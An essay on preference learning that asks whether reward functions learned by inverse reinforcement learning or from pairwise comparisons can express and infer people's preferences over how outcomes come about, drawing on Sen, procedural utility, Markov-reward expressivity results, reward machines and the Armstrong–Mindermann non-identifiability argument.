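# Should preference learning respect preferences over how good outcomes are brought about?

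## What it means to care how an outcome comes about

A process preference is a preference about how an outcome comes about, held even when the outcome itself is the same. Suppose a woman can serve her family a stew she cooks by hand or an identical stew from a kitchen machine. Both cost the same and are ready at the same time. If she would still rather cook, she has a process preference. Many people have similar preferences about deciding things for themselves or getting a fair hearing.

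Economists and philosophers have studied such preferences for decades. These preferences now matter to AI developers too, because many AI systems rely on preference learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, comparisons, ratings, demonstrations or statements. A system that had learned only which stews the family likes would rate the two dinners as equal, and would pick the machine if it were a penny cheaper.

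The cook's preference is instrumental if she cares about cooking because it tends to produce better results, such as a tastier stew or keeping up her skill. It is intrinsic if she cares about cooking for its own sake. Many real preferences are probably a mixture. An instrumental preference can also persist after the reason for it is gone, as when she keeps cooking out of habit years after the machine has become as good as she is. To an observer, that habit may look exactly like an intrinsic preference.

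### How a system learns what people want

Researchers usually describe a task in terms of states and actions. A state is the situation at one moment (onions in the pan, heat on, meat still raw), and an action is what someone does in that situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions. The outcome, in the everyday sense, is how the trajectory ends, here with a stew on the table. The two dinners have the same outcome but different trajectories, so the cook's preference is a ranking of trajectories with the same outcome.

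A reward function assigns numbers to what happens, and a learning system tries to maximise their expected total. In the standard form, each number depends only on the current state and action, so the function can express only some preferences about how an outcome comes about.

The system starts without the right reward function for stew, so it has to learn one. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's demonstrations follow from some unknown reward, and looks for the reward that best explains them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes most algorithms of this kind as a loop of two coupled steps. Typically, the program works out how someone pursuing a candidate reward would act, then adjusts the candidate by comparing those actions with the demonstrations, and repeats.

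Inverse reinforcement learning can capture preferences over how an outcome comes about as well as over the outcome itself. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes it recommended improved on the earlier ones by 16 to 24 percent on a global measure of quality. The trips revealed how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Two drivers may take different routes between the same two addresses, and a system that records those routes can learn that one of them likes the coast.

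However, it can only use what its designers chose to measure. In a common version, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, and learning means finding the weights. Without a feature that represents scenery, the learned reward can't include a weight for it.

People also do not always choose what they themselves consider best for them. Researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, with the odds depending on how much better the option is. Rawat and Rust point out that economists interpret the apparent randomness differently, since the person may be choosing deliberately, based on things the researcher cannot observe. The cook's reasons could easily be among those things.

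### Learning from comparisons

In the other main method, people choose between two possibilities instead of giving demonstrations, and a program fits a reward model, meaning a reward function learned from such comparisons or from ratings. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the version in which raters compare two short stretches of a trajectory. For language models, raters compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls the standard approach.

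The link between rewards and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two options, and e for the base of natural logarithms. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the hand-cooked stew has a reward of 2 and the machine's stew has a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the cook picks the hand-cooked one. With a gap of 3 the probability rises to 0.95, and with no gap it is 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it.

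Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from recorded choices. Each choice carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With a reward gap of 1 in favor of the hand-cooked stew, the penalty is 0.31 for choosing that stew and 1.31 for choosing the machine's. The program adjusts the rewards to minimize the total penalty. If the cook picks her own stew nine times in ten, the best-fitting gap is about 2.2.

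Now suppose the program receives only photographs of the finished plates. The photographs are identical, so both stews must get the same reward, and the model will predict an even split no matter how many choices it is trained on. It can account for the nine-to-one pattern in the data only as noise.

The formula is a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a deliberately minimal model and does not claim that human values really are single numbers. Real preferences can also be circular when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. The cook might prefer her own stew to the machine's because she made it, the machine's to a takeaway because it tastes better, and the takeaway to her own because she is tired. No assignment of rewards fits all three preferences. A rater's choice is also a judgment made under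 instructions and time pressure, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth. A rater told to judge the food may ignore how it was made, even if she cares about that a good deal.

### Sen's two kinds of outcome

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. He distinguished culmination outcomes, which include only the final result, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include the process that led to it.

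His example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host led her to it, but left to choose for herself, she takes a harder one because she does not want to be the person who grabs the best seat. She is inconsistent if judged by culmination outcomes, since she likes sitting in the comfortable chair but passes it up. The inconsistency disappears if she is judged by comprehensive outcomes, because being given the chair by the host and taking it herself are then different outcomes, and she likes only the first.

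This mistake would be worse than an omission in a learning system, because a program that watched the guest and kept track only of chairs would wrongly conclude that she likes hard ones and give her one at the next party.

### Procedural utility

Sen wrote about preferences and choice, but some economists have gone further and argued that procedures affect how well people's lives go. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) opens with a university faculty member who agrees entirely with a decision but is still unhappy because nobody consulted her. The paper defines procedural utility as the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalised processes, insofar as those processes support a positive sense of self.

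On their account, a good procedure does this by serving three psychological needs, which they take from research on self-determination. Autonomy is the need to organise one's own actions and to be their cause. Relatedness is the need to be connected with other people and to be a respected member of a group. Competence is the need to have some control over one's surroundings and to feel capable. Giving someone a say in a decision can serve all three, since it gives her some influence over the result and signals that the group takes her seriously.

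The concept is narrower than that of a process preference in two respects. First, it concerns institutions such as markets, courts, firms and democracies, and how they treat people, so it applies only loosely to the stew, although the idea of competence fits that example. Second, it concerns well-being, meaning pleasure and pain or satisfaction with life, whereas someone can prefer a process that makes her no happier. A climber who refuses bottled oxygen may be miserable and still stand by the choice. Evidence that a procedure raises well-being therefore supports the claim that people have reason to care about it, but a lack of such evidence would not show that they have no reason to.

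If procedures contribute to well-being, people should be willing to give up other goods for them, and Frey and colleagues expect a worker who values how a firm makes its decisions to accept a lower wage there. They add that the value of a procedure and the value of its outcome are not fully separate. A fair pay review is welcome in itself, but it also makes a poor award harder to dismiss, because the employee can no longer blame the boss. A system that added a fixed bonus for fairness would get cases like this wrong.

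### Is the process just part of the outcome?

An obvious objection is that any process can be included in the description of the outcome. On this view, the cook is choosing between two outcomes, "stew that I made" and "stew that a machine made", rather than between two ways of making the same stew. She prefers the first much as she might prefer lamb to beef. Process preferences would then be ordinary preferences over outcomes and would need no separate treatment.

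One can always redescribe an outcome to include how it came about. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, imagine a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against the same reform if they have not. No fixed ranking of "reform" and "no reform" fits both votes, but a ranking does fit if "reform" is split into "reform after due process" and "reform after a breach".

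Critics object that outcomes can be redescribed too freely. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss another of Sen's cases, a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered three slices, she takes the middle one. Offered only the two smaller slices, she takes the smallest, rejecting the slice she chose before. This breaks a basic rule of consistent choice, that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Relabeling the slices as "largest" and "next to largest" removes the violation, but only because the middle slice then counts as a different option in each choice, so the rule no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty".

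The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists who want to derive laws of supply and demand need a utility function over material goods. Philosophers use "utility" to cover everything an agent ultimately cares about, so the polite guest was never a problem for them. Schwarz accepts the consequence that any behaviour can fit the philosophers' theory, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way.

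Frey and colleagues also concede that if "outcome" covers everything people value, then procedural utility comes from an outcome. But they reply that in practice economists generally use "outcome" in their models to mean instrumental results, often sums of money, and leave procedures out. They compare procedural utility to transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing a deal. Economists explained more once they had a separate name for these costs, even though they had always been costs like any other.

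That reply seems right, and there is a stronger one for learning systems. Schwarz can count the cooking as part of the outcome, but a learner can't predict choices from a theory that fits every possible behaviour. To learn from Monday's choice what the cook will want on Friday, the system must treat the two evenings as alike in some respects and ignore the other details. If it treats every dinner, in full detail, as a separate outcome, no outcome ever recurs and it can't use past choices to predict later ones.

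Dietrich and List model a person as seeing each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which motivate her. The modeller has to specify in advance which properties might matter, much as a statistician chooses the variables for a regression. They recommend a generous list, but including every logically possible property would be bad method. The modeller also cannot identify the right properties from the options alone, because which ones motivate a person may become clear only from her choices and may change with the setting. Some properties depend on the situation as well as the option. For example, the same slice of cake can be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another.

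Treating the cooking as part of the outcome therefore settles very little. Someone still has to make sure that the system's data record who cooked and that its reward function can take this into account. She may care about making the meal herself, about the hour of quiet, or about her children watching her cook, and each of these would lead to different advice about the machine.

### Three separate questions

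Whether preference learning should respect preferences like the cook's depends on three things that are easy to confuse. One is expression, or whether any reward function of the kind that learning systems use can rank her two dinners as she does. Another is inference, because even with a suitable reward function, her choices might fit several explanations equally well, including a love of cooking, a distrust of machines and habit.

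The last question, which is partly ethical, is whether a system that has identified the preference should honour it. Many people say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like but cuts them off from reality. They may value contact with reality, or they may have status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. A good assistant would presumably defer to the value and help people overcome the bias. A system that succeeds at expression and inference can still go wrong by correcting something that a person was right to care about.

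## Theory: which process preferences a reward function can express

Whether a reward function can express a process preference depends on how much of what happened it takes as input. A reward that depends only on the final state can express none. A reward that also depends on actions can express some, and one that depends on earlier events as well can express more, but there are a few that no scalar reward can express.

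### Final states, actions and histories

A reward function that depends only on the final state must score the cook's two dinners equally, because both end with the same stew. A reward that depends on states and actions can separate them. If the stew is worth 8 and cooking by hand adds 1, the handmade dinner totals 9 and the other totals 8, which is the ranking the cook wants. Her preference therefore fits the standard form of reward, known as a Markov reward, which ignores earlier history. A reward on actions can also discourage a forbidden act. For example, a household robot might be able to clear a desk by throwing out the papers on it. A clear desk is worth 5 to the owner, but she doesn't want the robot to throw things out. If throwing things out has a reward of −10, clearing the desk this way totals −5 and leaving it alone totals 0, so the robot leaves it alone.

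Now suppose she doesn't mind the throwing as long as the robot asks first, and that she always says yes. Over two steps she has two rankings:

- "Ask, then throw" is better than "ask, then wait", because she has agreed and would like the desk clear.
- "Wait, then throw" is worse than "wait, then wait", because the robot never asked.

Asking changes nothing on the desk, so the state at the second step is the same in all four cases. The first ranking requires throwing to earn more reward than waiting in that state, and the second requires it to earn less, so no Markov reward can satisfy both rankings. A bonus for asking doesn't help, since it goes to both options in the first comparison and to neither in the second. The reward for throwing has to depend on whether the robot asked earlier.

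### A fair draw

Memory alone does not let a reward function express every process preference. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Peter Diamond had used a similar case in 1967 to argue against applying expected utility to society's choices.

Let A be the trajectory in which the daughter gets the treat and B the one in which the son gets it. Let u be any function that assigns a number to a whole trajectory. Then the expected value of the toss is

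½u(A) + ½u(B) ≤ max(u(A), u(B))

because an average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers. At least one of the sure allocations is therefore as good as the toss. This holds for every system that maximises an expected total, even one with a perfect memory.

A reward function can express the mother's preference if the trajectory records the toss. "Coin tossed, daughter gets the treat" is then a different trajectory from "daughter gets the treat". If every allocation after a toss is worth 1 and every allocation without one is worth 0, tossing earns the higher reward. Sen makes the same change when he moves from culmination outcomes, which leave out the process, to comprehensive outcomes, which include it.

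The record also helps after the toss. The losing child might argue that his mother should toss again, since she prefers a toss to a sure allocation. If her preferences can depend on the past, she can answer that he has had his chance. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for such preferences, which may depend on the full history but must always agree with the decision maker's future preferences once the next state is known.

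However, a two-headed coin would leave the same record of events as a fair coin that landed heads. The draw was fair because the other child could have won, and the record doesn't show that unless someone adds a note about the coin.

One could instead judge a system by the probabilities it produces. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. One of them assigns a number to each lottery over trajectories, so it can score the even toss highest. Another, regularised reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends on how the agent spreads its probability over actions. If that term rewards entropy, a measure of randomness, an even toss between the children gets a bonus of 0.69 and a sure choice gets none. But the bonus applies in every state, so the system would also be rewarded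 for choosing saucepans at random. The paper found that none of the 17 was both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the limits of Markov rewards more generally. They define a policy as a rule that picks an action for every state, and they consider three kinds of task:

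- a set of acceptable policies, which should all do better than the rest;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, again possibly incomplete.

For each kind, they proved that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. (A recent review, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restates the result for sets of policies as if it held in any finite environment. That is too strong. With one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express every possible set.)

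In their simplest example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one per direction, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy. The reason is easier to see with only two states. A preference for equal treatment has the same structure.

Suppose an official handles applications from North town and South town on alternate days, and can apply a lenient rule or a strict one. People will accept either rule, provided that both towns get the same one. Let n_L and n_S be the rewards for treating North leniently and strictly, and s_L and s_S the rewards for South. Then

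(n_L + s_L) + (n_S + s_S) = (n_L + s_S) + (n_S + s_L)

since both sides add up the same four numbers. The left side is the total for the two equal policies, and the right side is the total for the two unequal ones. If each equal policy beat each unequal one, the left side would have to be larger. Discounting later rewards changes the weight on each town but leaves the argument intact.

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. For a set of acceptable policies, it works in four steps:

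1. List the neighbours of the acceptable policies, meaning those that differ from one of them by a single action.
2. Compute how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
3. Require the acceptable policies to tie, and every neighbour to fall short by at least some margin.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the best margin is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward expresses the task.

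In the official's example, the tie requires n_L + s_L = n_S + s_S. Being strict only with South must lower the total reward by at least the margin, so s_L − s_S is at least the margin. The same holds for being strict only with North, so n_L − n_S is also at least the margin. The two differences add up to at least twice the margin, but the tie makes their sum zero. The margin therefore can't be positive, so the algorithm reports failure.

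They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to how often Markov rewards cannot express human preferences. The equal-treatment case is more worrying, because people often want conduct in one situation to match conduct in another.

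### Several aims, risk, and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter test, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly as well as pick the best one. Their reason is that training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the others affects what the system ends up doing.

They first consider a designer with several rewards, such as one for each child's share of treats. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes rules that favour whoever is worst off, put one aim strictly before another, or set a minimum for each. If one child has had three treats and the other one, a rule that favours the worse off gives the next treat to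 the second child. A Markov reward cannot do this because it does not depend on how many treats each child has already had.

Markov rewards generally cannot express risk aversion either, for a related reason. Someone may prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The usual way to model this is to apply a curve to the total reward, so that extra reward counts for less as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, the only changes to the total that another Markov reward can reproduce are rescaling and adding a constant. The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, so exceptions are possible in particular environments.

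Their third result is the most relevant to process preferences. They call a task modal if it depends on what was possible along the way, as with "you should always be able to return to the start". A preference for having the right to make a decision is often modal. Suppose two assistants pay the same bills on the same days, but only one lets the owner cancel any payment until midnight. Even if she never cancels a payment, and the events are therefore identical, she may care a great deal about which assistant she has.

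In any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal task does. A designer could list the states in which the owner can still cancel, and reward the assistant for staying in them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward matches the task's ranking in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference. If the bank changes its cancellation rules, the designer's list is wrong. A reward for tossing a coin fails in the same way when someone swaps the coin for a two-headed one.

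### Which axioms process preferences break

These examples do not establish which preferences a Markov reward can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) answer that question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories. They prove that, when the discount can vary with the latest observation and action, a Markov reward can express the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four are the axioms of standard expected utility theory.

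| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects compare, if only as equally good | Someone has no ranking of a just procedure against a merciful one |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The cook's circular ranking of her own stew, the machine's and a takeaway |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged | The mother prefers a toss to either sure allocation |
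| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Someone rules out lying at any odds |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories can shrink the gap between them but cannot reverse it | The owner accepts throwing only after the robot has asked |

The mother is indifferent between A and B. A 50/50 mixture of A and B is the toss, and a 50/50 mixture of B with B is B. Independence then implies that the toss is exactly as good as B, which she denies.

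The fifth axiom is less familiar. If t is an event and t·A is the history A with t placed in front, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

If t is asking, A is throwing and B is waiting, then the owner's preferences make the left side positive and the bracketed expression negative, so γ(t) would have to be negative. A preference for equal treatment violates the same axiom, because leniency with South is better only after leniency with North.

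The owner and the mother are not irrational. As with Sen's guest and the comfortable chair, the inconsistency disappears once the record includes the question or the toss. But a fuller record does not always help. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy still won't be able to after learning more about the procedures. She is not merely indifferent, because then a small improvement to one procedure would settle the matter. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

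Absolute prohibitions also remain a problem however much detail the reward function includes, because a system will still risk a large penalty if the chance of incurring it is small enough. If lying has a reward of −1,000, and a plan with a one in 2,000 chance of a lie gains 1 elsewhere, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the system takes the plan. With a penalty of a million, it would still accept any chance below one in a million for the same gain. In a known, finite environment, a designer could in principle set the penalty high enough to get the best policy right, but the same penalty might be too low in another environment.

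*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows what can replace the penalty. It drops continuity and adds one outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe prospect. Such preferences need a reward with two parts. The system compares options on the first part, here the probability of lying, and uses the second only to break exact ties. This captures the prohibition, but if every plan carries some minute chance of a lie, exact ties hardly ever occur, so the owner's other preferences hardly ever affect the choice. The sequential version of the theory also assumes that past events don't affect preferences over future ones, so it can't express the permission rule without extra memory.

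### Reward machines

The standard fix for the permission case is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. A reward machine does this compactly with an automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur. The reward depends on the machine's current state and the latest event.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward machine as a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for giving rewards. A labelling function turns each observation and action into a set of named events. This version allows moves between states to be uncertain, which would suit a case where the owner doesn't always hear the question.

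For the desk, two events are enough, "permission granted" and "papers thrown". The machine starts in the state "no permission".

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | Permission granted | Permission | 0 |
| No permission | Papers thrown | No permission | −10 |
| Permission | Papers thrown | No permission | 5 |
| Either | Anything else | Same as before | 0 |

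"Ask, then throw" now totals 5 and "ask, then wait" totals 0, while "wait, then throw" totals −10 and "wait, then wait" totals 0. These totals match both of the owner's rankings. If the robot treats the desk and the machine together as one state, the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning algorithms apply. The combined problem has four states, because the desk and the machine each have two.

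Even a machine this small requires its designer to decide what permission means. Here, permission lapses after one use. If the third row left the machine in the "permission" state, a single yes would let the robot clear the desk from then on.

Within a single conversation, a language model's reward can more easily depend on earlier events, because the reward model usually scores a response together with the whole prompt. Its input can therefore include a permission that the user gave ten messages ago, but not one that the user gave in another conversation or by telephone.

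Reward machines still maximise the expected sum of rewards, so they can't express the mother's preference unless the toss has a label, and they can't express an absolute prohibition at all.

### What the extra memory costs

More memory usually requires more data. A machine that tracks ten separate yes-or-no facts may need 2^10, or 1,024, states, and the learner has to find out how to act in each.

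Bourel and colleagues show how much it helps to know the machine's structure. They measure regret, which is how much less reward a learner gets while learning than the best policy would. For a standard method that ignores the structure, the upper bound on regret grows with Q × O × √A, where Q is the number of machine states, O the number of observations and A the number of actions. For one version of their algorithm, it grows with √(Q²E + O²A), where E is the largest number of relevant events in any machine state. With 10 machine states, 100 observations, 4 actions and 3 relevant events, these factors are 2,000 and about 200. The other main factors are the same, so the bound for their algorithm is roughly ten times lower. But their learner observes which state the machine is in, which assumes that someone has already worked out what needs to be remembered.

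*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. A full history soon grows too large to use directly, so the paper's algorithm learns a compact memory and a policy together, training the memory to help earn reward. In tests on a range of tasks, it did better than methods that train the memory to predict future observations. The environment supplies the reward in these tests, and if the reward ignores permission, the memory is not trained to keep track of it. Learning the reward from people is a separate problem, and Skalse and Abate describe the work on learning non-Markovian rewards as quite limited.

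The designer also has to choose the events in advance, just as Dietrich and List's modeller must choose the properties. Without a label for "permission granted", no machine built from the remaining labels can distinguish an authorised clearance from an unauthorised one.

A richer list of features can also bring disagreements to light. Suppose three relatives always end up at the same seaside town, but differ over how to choose it:

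- Ana prefers a vote to drawing lots, and drawing lots to letting their mother decide.
- Ben prefers drawing lots to their mother deciding, and that to a vote.
- Cleo prefers their mother deciding to a vote, and a vote to drawing lots.

Two of the three prefer a vote to drawing lots, two prefer drawing lots to letting the mother decide, and two prefer letting the mother decide to a vote. If the data record only the destination, the three methods look identical. If the data also record the method, the learner has to fit a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model matches a two-to-one majority only when the two rewards differ by 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but the differences around any cycle must add up to zero.

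Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They split a reward model's avoidable error into a part that comes from treating different responses as identical and a part that comes from majorities that no single set of rewards can match. Under mild conditions, their lower bound on the first part falls as the features become richer, while their lower bound on the second rises. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest when the features were of intermediate richness.

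That is a reason for care when fitting reward models, but a weaker reason not to record the process. A reward function can always ignore an extra feature, so adding one cannot worsen the best fit possible in principle. The relatives disagreed before anyone recorded the method, and if the data show that disagreement, a learner may be able to do something other than average it away.

### When some reward fits everything

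If unlimited memory is allowed, the question of expression becomes almost empty. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms already guarantee a reward that depends on history. They define the reward for a new event as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

r(event, given history) = u(history followed by event) − u(history)

Adding these up cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the whole history minus that of an empty one. The reward is correct by construction, but it only restates the preference. Computing it may also require remembering everything that has happened.

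It is just as easy to find a reward that fits any given behaviour. If the reward is 1 for whatever action the agent would take after each possible history, and 0 for every other action, the agent's behaviour is optimal. This works for a robot that asks permission and for one that throws out papers only on Tuesdays. The reward doesn't even need to depend on history if the behaviour depends only on the current state, since Skalse and Abate note that for any such fixed rule, some Markov reward makes it optimal. The existence of a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that anyone has the corresponding preference. Schwarz accepted a similar point about the philosophers' utility theory, which can fit any behaviour.

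Results about which preferences a reward function can express are informative because they restrict what counts as a reward fitting a preference. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank inferior policies correctly, as well as identify the best one. One can also require the same reward to work in more than one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that there may be no such reward even when a suitable one exists for each environment separately.

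For preference learning, the most useful restriction is probably a limit on the size of the memory and the list of events. The two-state permission machine could not reproduce the Tuesday robot or most other patterns, so if it matched what an owner approved over a thousand clearances, and still did at a different desk, that would be some evidence that she cares about being asked. A machine with a separate state for every history would fit the thousand clearances perfectly, but it would treat her slips and moods as preferences. Like a learner that treats every dinner as a separate outcome, it also could not predict the next clearance.

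## Theory: why behaviour alone does not separate a value from a mistake

Suppose a system's reward function can express the cook's preference, and the system has observed her cooking by hand on hundreds of evenings. Either a love of cooking or a mistaken belief about the machine could still explain her behaviour. Even if the system could rule out every mistake, it would not learn from her choices whether she wants to be the one who chooses.

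### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. Her rationality, ignorance and biases all belong to the planner. Her policy is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to recover p and R from it.

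To make the inference as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the cook's policy, π, perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer still cannot tell from the policy alone what she values, because for any reward function, some planner ignores its input and always returns π. With such a planner, the cook would behave the same way whether she loved cooking, hated it or cared only about football.

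Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and watching an optimal person in enough different environments removes most of the remaining doubt. More environments don't help separate values from mistakes, because a person can plan suboptimally in all of them. The possible harm is also large. If every reward remains possible, then for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

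### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Infinitely many theories also fit the data in science, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner returns her policy regardless.
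- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does, and her planner always picks the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does, and her planner always picks the lowest.

Each absurd pair of planner and reward takes only a few more instructions than the policy itself. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. In a talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational".

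The first two pairs lead to opposite errors about process preferences. A helper that assumes the cook wants nothing has no reason to care how she makes dinner, while one that assumes she is fully rational has to respect everything she does, including burning the onions.

Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged. The same behaviour therefore fits both "she likes cooking and is good at getting what she likes" and "she hates cooking and is good at getting what she hates", and the two explanations are almost equally simple.

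Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, and one person's judgments can change when someone argues with her. Nobody has found a simple rule for judging what is rational, despite a very long search.

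This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that the sensible explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might work through wants and biases. The point about the twin doesn't depend on the conjecture, though, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't separate a value from a mistake.

On their account, the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observation can supply these. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about one another's motives.

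In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but she calls in either case. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might tell the rewards apart, but only if they knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

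### Three reasons to cook by hand

An observer who is willing to assume a short list of explanations can do better. Suppose the cook's stew and the machine's are equally good, and that one of three things adds 2 units to cooking by hand:

- She values cooking.
- She falsely believes that the machine's stew is worse.
- She feels a pull toward whatever is the default, which at present is cooking.

The logistic rule gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88 percent, that she cooks in all three cases. If she cooks because of a false belief, proof that the meals are equal removes the belief, so the gap falls to zero and she cooks half the time. If she cooks because it is the default, and the machine now makes dinner unless she stops it, the pull toward the default favours the machine by 2 units and she cooks only 12 percent of the time.

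| Chance that she cooks | Values cooking | False belief | Pull toward the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| After proof that the meals are equal | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| With the machine as the default | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| With both changes | 88% | 50% | 12% |

We would learn more from a few evenings with both changes than from years of ordinary ones. If she cooks on nine out of ten such evenings, the odds of a value over a false belief rise by a factor of about 39, and the odds of a value over the default rise by a factor of nearly nine million.

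On ordinary evenings, a standard learner would infer that she has a reward of 2 for cooking, whichever explanation was true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the model of a person's behaviour is wrong, a reward can fit the behaviour without being the person's own.

A system that only imitated her could ignore the question, since it would be right 88 percent of the time as long as nothing changed, but explanations of behaviour matter when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been high and had hardly varied, so economists had to estimate what drivers wanted before they could predict the effect of lower taxes.

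Observing more ordinary evenings doesn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only those records behaves identically in both worlds. Its chances of taking each action add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Reliable statements from the person or interventions such as changing the default can distinguish the two worlds.

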